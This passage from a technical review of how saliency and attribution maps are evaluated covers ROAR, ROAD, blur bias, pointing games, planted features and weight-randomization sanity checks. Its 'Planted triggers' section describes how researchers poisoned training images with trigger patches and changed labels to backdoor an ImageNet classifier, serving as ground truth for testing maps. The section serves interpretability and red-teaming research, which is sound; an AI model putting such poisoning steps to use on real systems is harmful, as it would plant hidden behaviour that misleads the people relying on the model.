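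Hooker and colleagues agree that the retrained network is a different model, but they defend the test. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. This defense is reasonable when accuracy drops, but in the decoy case it doesn't, and ROAR would still give the map a low score. Even a drop is indirect evidence. A careful hand-drawn outline of the bird would score well under ROAR for any bird classifier, including one that relied on the branch. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, whereas AOPC measures one particular model.

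Redundant features cause a similar problem, even without planted pixels. Suppose two features are equally informative and a simple classifier, such as a decision stump, uses only one of them. The correct map ranks that feature first, but removing it doesn't make a retrained stump less accurate, because the stump can use the other instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a random ranking can then appear better than the best possible one. Their remedy is to recompute the map after each round of retraining, so that the second feature ranks first once the new model depends on it. For a linear model that explicitly discards some features, a simpler remedy is to prevent the new model from using those features too.

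The main experiment was too large for Hooker and colleagues to recompute the maps, and they argued that deep networks don't need this because all their inputs can contribute to a prediction. The argument is weak, since a network that can use every pixel may still rely on a few, as in the decoy example. They also measured accuracy at five levels of removal, expecting all the redundant pixels to be gone at some point. That helps only if a ranking places the redundant copies near each other, and a map faithful to a network that uses one copy need not do so.

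*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives a small numerical example of two maps that ROAR can't distinguish. Two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), which matches the difference, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only when both are removed, and ROAR rates the maps equally. The GOAR test subtracts the map from the image gradually, in proportion to its scores, instead of deleting whole pixels. A diffusion model then turns the result back into a realistic image before retraining.

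The computation ROAR requires also limits who can use it and on what. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each, which meant training 120 networks per dataset, and left out ImageNet for that reason. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, although its other image tests used ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues accepted the extra computation because, in their view, a fill value is uninformative only once a network has trained on it. EVAL-X, which Park and colleagues describe as a variant of ROAR, is a compromise that requires less computation. It trains a single substitute network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked,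 and uses that network to score the maps.

### ROAD and the information in the holes

Retraining also introduces an error that ordinary deletion curves do not have, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR covers it with gray. The new network can still tell the side from the position of the gray area, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

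Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white pictures of the pixels a method would remove. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask has no meaningful shape, so the real methods probably had a handicap in the 2019 comparison that the random control did not. Mask shapes may also have inflated the methods' results under KAR, where recognizing an outline makes the network's task easier.

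The leak has an exact expression in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the removed pixels have received their fill values. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the total information the damaged image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the damaged image is known. With a constant fill, the mask can be read off the image, so the third term is zero and the leak from the mask counts in full. With a fill that hides the mask, the second and third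 terms nearly cancel.

Rong and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with an estimate from the surrounding pixels, a method they call noisy linear imputation. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When some neighbors were also removed, the averages form a system of linear equations that can be solved quickly. The method adds a little random noise to keep a network from detecting the interpolated pixels by their smoothness.

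They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Versions compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
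| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the ranking once the new fill was in place, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining from their benchmark, ROAD (Remove And Debias). Scoring Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

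ROAD avoids most of the computation ROAR requires. It also tests the original network instead of a replacement, which addresses the reviewer's question about what ROAR measures. It reduces distribution shift but cannot remove it, because an interpolated patch still looks smoother than a real one. It doesn't solve redundancy, and it works only for images because the fill depends on neighboring pixels resembling each other. The correlations show that different versions of the test now agree much better, but a shared bias could also explain the agreement. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding relevant ones.

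The new fill also changed the ranking. With a constant fill, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants on CIFAR-10 under ROAR, but the best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the noisy linear fill, it was the best in both removal orders. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions, which had been far ahead of plain Integrated Gradients in 2019, came third and fourth. The squared version of Guided Backprop, however, remained among the best methods.

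### The bias toward blurry maps

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested testing a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, and one of them warned Hooker and colleagues that a map's coarseness might bias ROAR. The published results include no coarse method.

Later experiments gave the reviewers reason for concern. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a new method with grainy maps did worse than Grad-CAM under ROAR, but a version with smoother maps did better. Grainy maps probably do worse because they leave small parts of each feature visible, which the retrained network can use, whereas smooth maps cover the feature completely. Zhang and colleagues suspected the same cause when their own finely detailed maps scored slightly below Grad-CAM's. The difference disappeared when they smoothed their maps.

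The arrangement of removed pixels can greatly affect accuracy, even when the rankings contain no information about a model. On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network still reaches 62.0% accuracy when 90% of the pixels are removed individually at random, but only 5.3% when the same share is removed in random blocks. Removing scattered pixels leaves a sparse sample of the whole bird, from which a network can reconstruct most of what it needs, but removing blocks eliminates entire wings and heads.

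The same comparison suggests why ROAD should have this bias too. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so ROAD's fill can restore an isolated pixel fairly accurately from the pixels around it. The fill has much less information about pixels in the middle of a large hole.

A short proof shows why a better score after blurring cannot reflect more knowledge of the model. Let $Z$ be the model, $X$ the image, $A$ the attribution map and $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map. Someone who blurs a map needs only the map, so once $A$ and $X$ are known, $\tilde{A}$ reveals nothing further about $Z$, which means that $I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid A,X) = 0$. The information in the two maps together is therefore the same as the information in $A$ alone, and it can also be split the other way round:

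$$I(Z;A\mid X) = I(Z;A,\tilde{A}\mid X) = I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) + I(Z;A\mid \tilde{A},X) \ge I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)$$

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. This result is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, and it applies to any other change made to a map without using the model again.

A map with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, as an example with two-bit inputs shows. Suppose the first bit always equals the label and the second equals it 75% of the time. One network uses only the first bit, and another uses only the second. A perfect map points to whichever bit the network uses, while a constant map always points to the first. For the network that uses the second bit, ROAR removes that bit under the perfect map, and a retrained network reaches 100% accuracy using the first. Under the constant map,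 ROAR removes the first bit, and no retrained network can exceed 75%. ROAR treats lower accuracy as better, so the constant map gets the better score. For the other network, the two maps tie. Each map's mask is the same for every input, so its shape reveals nothing about the label, and better replacement values would not help as long as the test retrains. Removing the bits and testing the original network without retraining would rank the maps correctly in this case.

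Real maps follow the same pattern as the random blocks. Blurring them improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and in 78 of 81 with ROAD's fill. Grad-CAM gained less than other methods because its maps are already coarse. Smoothness also closely predicted the ROAR result among unblurred maps. Total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels in a map, is lower for smoother maps. It alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

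This doesn't prove that a blurred map is less faithful. Blurring can remove noise, so the blurred map may be more accurate even though it contains less information. If importance belongs to whole regions, spreading each pixel's score over its neighbors is a sensible correction. But the correction comes from knowledge about photographs, and it would improve the benchmark score just as much if the map contained no information about the network.

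This weakens the 2019 ranking at both ends. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects. Averaging probably smooths their maps, since squared gradients can't cancel each other out as signed ones do. Their lead over random pixels therefore reflects both finding the object and removing it in solid pieces. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed a random control as smooth as the saliency maps. On CUB-200, switching from random pixels to random blocks lowers accuracy by 57 points, while the squared and averaged gradient beat random pixels by 52 points on ImageNet. A control with no access to the model can therefore produce a gap of that size, although the datasets and training differ too much to conclude that the winners would lose to random blocks.

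The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop may have scored worse than random removal partly because of the signed ordering and the leaking masks, so their scores are poor evidence that they reveal nothing about the network. The finding about distribution shift is more secure because it came from random removal and does not depend on any attribution method.

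## Comparing the map with a known answer: pointing games and planted features

A deletion curve tests the original network on images unlike those it trained on, and ROAR tests a different network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a sound benchmark should change neither the model nor the kind of input it receives, and should supply a correct attribution to check the map against. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare evaluating a map without such a reference to judging how well an algorithm has sorted unlabeled data into groups when nobody knows the true groups.

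The pointing game, the best-known test that compares a saliency map with a known answer, checks the map against the labeled object. However, the features that make a label correct may not be the ones the model uses.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the game to test their own attribution method. Excitation Backprop starts at a class and passes a probability backward through the network's positive weights, so the pixels that feed the class most strongly end up with the highest values. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which helps when a zebra is standing next to the elephant. The game goes as follows:

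1. Name a category of object that is present in the image, and compute the map for it.
2. Find the highest-scored point on the map.
3. Count a hit if that point lies on an object of the category, or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.

The accuracy for each category is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over categories. People have already drawn boxes or outlines around the objects in the test images. The 15-pixel margin is there for very coarse maps, some of which are only 7 pixels across on the shorter side.

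Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method can do well without any information about the network. Always pointing at the center scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on MS COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. On one network, LRP scored 68.1% on VOC, slightly below the center baseline. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which the object takes up less than a quarter of the image and another category is present. The center baseline scores only 42.6% on the difficult subset of VOC.

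Petsiuk and colleagues also tested RISE on the pointing game and reported its deletion and insertion scores. They took the other methods' pointing-game results from the earlier work.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 76.00% | 65.80% | 37.10% | 30.40% |
| Deconvolution | 75.50% | 73.00% | 38.60% | 38.2% |
| Excitation Backprop | 76.90% | 80.90% | 39.50% | 46.8% |
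| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 80.00% | 89.20% | 49.60% | 57.4% |
| CAM | – | 90.60% | – | 58.4% |
| RISE | 87.33% | 88.94% | 50.71% | 55.58% |

RISE has the highest hit rate on VGG16, by more than 7 points on VOC, but ranks third on ResNet50, where CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, ranks first. CAM has no VGG16 score because it works only on networks without fully connected layers. Its absence explains only part of the change in ranking. Contrastive Excitation Backprop is far behind RISE on VGG16 but level with it on ResNet50, where the gap of 0.26 points is smaller than RISE's standard deviation of 0.61. The photographs and boxes are the same for both networks, so the hit rate depends on the network as well as the method. The gradient even drops below the center baseline when the network changes.

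### When the box is the wrong answer

In the car-and-road example of Petsiuk and colleagues, a map that correctly highlights the road fails the pointing game. Their network was imaginary, but the paper that introduced the game contains a likely real case. Excitation Backprop's map for "sink" highlighted the faucet. Zhang and colleagues list this as a failure and explain that faucets and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognize sinks by their faucets, the map was right. Elsewhere they present a map for "father" that mostly highlights a child as a discovery about what the classifier had learned. The pointing game would have counted that map as a miss if the box had been drawn around the man.

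The game can also give a high score to a map that has nothing to do with the model. An object detector with no access to the classifier would score a hit almost every time, even if the classifier used only the road. This was less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted maps that locate objects and said that their goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decisions. It matters when researchers use the hit rate to measure faithfulness.

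The pointing game is still informative if there is separate evidence that the network relies on the objects. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good explanation of such a network should score high. One way to get this evidence is to move the objects to new backgrounds and check whether the predictions stay the same. Images with several categories are also more useful than images with one, because a method that points to the same place for every category will miss at least one of two separate objects.

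### Making the network use a planted feature

Researchers can build a dataset so that they know which features the network should rely on, rather than assume that it uses the object. For the BAM benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of scenes, such as a dog into a bamboo forest. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's stayed at 95.5%. A faithful method should therefore attribute more importance to the dog when it explains the object network than when it explains the scene network. BAM needs only this comparison, not an exact value for any pixel.

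BAM has three scores. The first is the difference in the credit the object receives from the two networks' maps. The second is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less credit than the scenery it covers. For the third, Yang and Kim added a dog-like pattern optimized to leave the network's output unchanged, and counted how often the map of that area changed by less than 10%. Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient rarely gave false credit within a single network, but its maps differed little between the two networks. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the dog pattern much more credit than they had given the same area without it.

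Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a scene network could rely on the scene and ignore a planted dog, even if the dog predicts the label. Yang and Kim had checked this for their networks. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%, so the network was using it. The objection holds for benchmarks without such a check. Zhou and colleagues retrained a network on an earlier dataset in which the background perfectly predicted "dog" or "bird". The network could classify the images from the animal alone as well as from the background alone, so the supposed correct answer, that it used only the background, was wrong.

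Their solution is to make every other feature useless. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They then altered the images in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. If it does much better, it must be using the alteration. The score is the share of the map's total credit that falls in the region $F$ where alterations can occur:

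$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$. In an image without a watermark, $F$ includes the place where the watermark would have been, since a network can legitimately use its absence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$ and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% test accuracy. They expected nearly all the credit to fall inside $F$, but none of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit inside $F$ when $F$ covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so they could mislead people about why a network gave the negative answer.

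The target of nearly 100% is somewhat strict. High accuracy shows that the network uses the alteration, but other pixels can affect its score without changing the decision, and a faithful map would assign them some importance. It is unclear how much of the shortfall this explains.

### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network to make a particular trigger produce a particular wrong output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used small pictures as the triggers for its saliency test. The researchers pasted a trigger, as a 64-by-64 patch, into one in every 3,000 training images, changed the label, and trained an existing ImageNet network for two more epochs. Pasting a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture then made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and pasting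 in a clownfish produced "albatross" 93.3% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The correct map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods from the widely used Captum software library on 100 images with patches and correlated each map with the correct one. They used an edge detector as a control and repeated the test on a ResNet50 and a VGG19. Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it modestly on average.

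This test was easier than real debugging because the images already contained the trigger. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw may not have such images. The result is therefore evidence against debugging with saliency maps, but a low correlation is weaker evidence that a map is unfaithful. The patch covers about 8% of a 224-by-224 image, and the network may recognize it from a part, such as the smiley's eyes and mouth. A map that uniformly highlighted a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full mask. The maps also ranged from −1 to 1, so positive and negative scores within the patch could partly cancel in the correlation even when the map is concentrated there.

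Occlusion may also have had an advantage because the trigger was compact and occlusion covers one compact region at a time. Casper and colleagues caution that it works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

Yang and colleagues use triggers in a way that depends less on the outline of the patch. Their benchmark, BackX, takes an image with a trigger and replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the map is good, this should remove the trigger. BackX is a removal test, but it doesn't require choosing a fill value because the replacement pixels come from the original image.

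### Setting the weights by hand

A network with perfect accuracy may still ignore a feature its designers planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, one for each class, each with a large object in the center and a small one near the edge. The network learned to classify both correctly, and it still did so when only the edge object was left. When only the central object was left, it was right half the time, so it had ignored that object. An experiment with two training pictures can't show how often this happens.

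To avoid the problem, they trained nothing and set the weights by hand. The network's task is to name the most common color among patches on a plain background. For whole numbers, a few ReLU units can compute $I_N(x)$, which is 1 if $x = N$ and 0 otherwise. Three of these make a detector for the color $(R, G, B)$:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The sum reaches 3 only if all three values match, so the detector outputs 1 for the exact color and 0 for any other. Later layers count the pixels of each color, so every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of the target color are evidence for the answer, pixels of other patch colors are evidence against it, and background pixels have no effect.

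AttributionLab scores a map by its precision (how much of its credit falls on relevant pixels) and its recall (how much of the relevant area it credits). It combines them into an F1 score, with 0.5 as the pass mark. These were the main results:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but could not reliably tell which counted for the answer and which against it.
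- LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into segments.
- Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when their baseline was the true background color, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0).
- Grad-CAM passed on pixels that counted for the answer, after the researchers smoothed the correct map to suit its coarse output.

A person can barely distinguish the two baseline colors, yet with a black baseline every background pixel differs from the baseline and can receive credit. That credit may correctly explain why the network's output differs from its output for a black image, but AttributionLab does not score maps on that comparison.

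The same setup can test removal metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by F1 score and compared that ranking with those from insertion and deletion. The rank correlations were 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added channels that respond unpredictably to any color outside the designed set, imitating a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar images. The correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. Because they controlled everything else, this is unusually direct evidence that distribution shift can make a removal metric less reliable.

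### Do artificial answers carry over?

Recent work disagrees about whether hand-set weights are necessary. *XAI-Units* (2025) holds that correct attributions derived from artificial data can be trusted only if the model is handcrafted too. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) trains an ordinary network on geometric shapes placed over *Where's Waldo?* scenes. It assumes that the network uses the shapes, and considers this reasonable because the backgrounds don't predict the class. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for planting features in time series, makes a similar assumption for accurate models but flags it as a risk. It is safer to assume that a network uses some part of a shape than that it uses the whole shape, since it might identify a square by one corner.

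Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the answer instead of assuming it. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. The importance of a part $S_j$ is the drop in the trained network's output when the part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is within the network's training distribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to silhouettes, time series and tables, and found that none of the nine methods they tested consistently matched the measured answer.

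Which method won depended on the metric used to compare the map with the answer. On silhouettes, Integrated Gradients overlapped slightly more with the correct map than LIME did (0.38 against 0.29, where 1 is perfect). On a score for separating important places from random ones, LIME had 0.93 and Integrated Gradients 0.51, which is about chance. LIME benefited from a segmentation step that separates the bird from the background. On tables, the gradient had an overlap of 0.98, but this is nearly guaranteed because the "correct" importance of a column is the change in output when its value drops by a hundredth of its range, which is close to the definition of a gradient.

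A measured answer therefore also depends on which question is asked. If inputs A and B are redundant, so that either is enough for a yes, the formula above gives both a score of zero. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) accept more than one correct answer: the smallest set of inputs that settles the class, which is either A or B, or the largest set of relevant inputs, which is both. Even so, every method they analyzed missed needed information in some of their logical tasks. AttributionLab avoids this problem because its network counts pixels.

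Planted features may also not resemble the features ordinary networks use. Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success on natural images, but reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. *AttributionLab* likewise uses its test only to reject methods. This reasoning is sound if the artificial test is easier in every way that matters to the method, but it isn't always. For example, the difference between black and near-black is decisive for a network that detects exact colors, while an ordinary network probably responds more gradually. *AttributionLab* also found that changing the baseline changed the maps of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, but it shows this with example pictures and has no correct answer to score the maps against.

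Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whose benchmark is the newest of these, acknowledge that artificial data may miss the complexity of real cases, and recommend using their tests alongside evaluations in real applications. Zhou and colleagues had suggested using image generators to plant more realistic features. Casper and colleagues came closer to natural features by taking unedited photographs that contained a fork and relabeling them as "cicada". The network learned this rule less well than it learned the patches, giving the planted answer for 30.8% of images with forks. But Casper and colleagues tested the 16 saliency methods only on the patches, so we don't know how the methods would have handled the fork.

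## Randomizing the model: sanity checks for saliency maps

Known-answer tests need a network whose reasoning researchers already know, usually one built for the test. Randomization tests work on any network because they don't require a correct map. They compare two saliency maps of the same image, one from a trained network and one from a copy with randomized weights. If the maps look alike, the attribution method probably isn't showing what the network learned.

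Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed running such tests before relying on a method. They compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which looks strikingly like some saliency maps and often highlights what seems relevant to the class. But an edge detector takes only the image as input, so its output is the same whether the network is trained or untrained. It therefore can't help anyone debug a model, and neither can an attribution method with the same property, however convincing its maps are.

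The test is pass-or-fail because a change in the map is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A procedure that returned new random numbers for every network would pass. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four of their measures, as low as a map that had changed completely would score. Passing therefore removes one reason to reject a method but doesn't measure how good it is. Failing rules out a method only for tasks that depend on what the researchers randomized.

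### The two tests

The first test randomizes the network's weights:

1. Compute the map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

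This is the cascading version. In the independent version, the researchers randomize one layer at a time and leave the rest as trained, to see which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

The second test randomizes the training labels:

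1. Shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7.
2. Train a network of the same design until it exceeds 95% accuracy on the training images. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
3. Compare its maps of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

If a saliency map for a CT scan stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

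Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, one between the signed scores and one between their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which summarize the directions of the edges in each picture. None of these measures has a natural cutoff between passing and failing.

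### What passed and what failed

Guided Grad-CAM, which appears in the table below, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to give it finer detail.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Depends on the measure |
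| Gradient times input | Outline remains, signs change | Depends on the measure |

In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backprop map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

The label test gave similar but less sharp results. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop's maps also changed visibly, but they still assigned positive scores to most of the digit. This is weaker evidence against Guided Backprop than the weight test provides, because a network that has memorized a picture of a 3 may well have used most of the 3 to do so, and a faithful map would then highlight most of it too.

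Two details complicate the weight results in the table. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed, perhaps because its maps are so smooth. The Guided Backprop result was also partly due to a software error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when randomizing the early layers. In their own runs, the Guided Backprop map still did not change when they randomized the last layer, so the failure is real but concerns the later layers.

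### Signs and the shape of the input

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed well above zero. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline. Randomizing the network scrambles the gradient but leaves the input unchanged. On MNIST, where the background is zero, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is. The digit's outline therefore appears in every map, and only the signs and sizes of the values within it depend on the network.

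The disagreement over signs began with a workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that randomly initialized and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the method does respond to randomization if the signs are kept, and they printed the sum of the scores under each map. The completeness axiom requires this sum to change whenever randomization changes the gap between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues answered in their full paper that people can't usually see such a property in a picture. Both sides seem to be right. The numbers depend on the model, but someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values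 could mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation directly by leaving out the multiplication by the input. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage onward. They recommend computing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of a map's appearance comes from the input.

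They also ran the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed completely, with or without the multiplication, and they conclude that the results for images don't carry over to text. The difference may be partly due to the choice of measure. For text they used cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, and the signed rank correlation for images had also fallen to zero.

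### Why Guided Backprop reproduces the image

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why Guided Backprop barely reacts to random weights. Let the output be $f = \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$, where $w_i$ is the pattern that hidden unit $i$ responds to and $v_i$ is its effect on the output. The gradient is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over the active units, those with $w_i\cdot x > 0$. Guided Backprop also drops the units with a negative effect:

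$$R = \sum_{i:\; w_i\cdot x>0,\; v_i>0} v_i\,w_i$$

Every pattern left in this sum points partly toward the image $x$. If the weights are random, the parts that point elsewhere go in all directions and largely cancel, while the parts along $x$ add up. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) that with enough hidden units the result is approximately the image itself. In the ordinary gradient, units with negative effects cancel the contribution along $x$ too, leaving what looks like noise. Zheng and colleagues argue that this alignment builds up layer by layer in deeper networks.

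Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in methods that pass only positive evidence backward. These include a common variant of LRP and Excitation Backprop, the method that came with the pointing game. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Any starting vector $v$ then gives

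$$c\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c,$$

which always points in the direction $c$. The class being explained enters only through $v$, so it can change the size of the map or flip its sign, but not its shape. On a VGG-16 network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues examined eight families of methods that modify backpropagation. Of the methods as originally proposed, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the network's later layers. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative evidence influence each other. When the researchers separated the two kinds of evidence, its maps no longer depended on the later layers either.

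### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps may reflect the images rather than the attribution method. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, the correct maps for the random and trained networks could look alike, and a faithful method would fail the test. Many ImageNet images raise the same problem because they contain one centered object.

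Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize the damaged pictures. In another, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included the espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photographs for a random one, so Guided Backprop passed the test.

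The evidence comes from comparing example maps by eye, but the differences are plausible given how the method works. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with one in which every layer was random. A method that ignores the later layers can pass that comparison if the earlier layers have learned to filter out the baboon. Zheng and colleagues report something similar for an ordinary ImageNet network, where the map of a bird loses the surrounding leaves and branches but keeps the bird's edges. Guided Backprop therefore reveals something about a trained network, but it can't show how the last layer turns the earlier layers' features into one class rather than another.

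Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that even a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the existing methods. The test gave them no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backprop.

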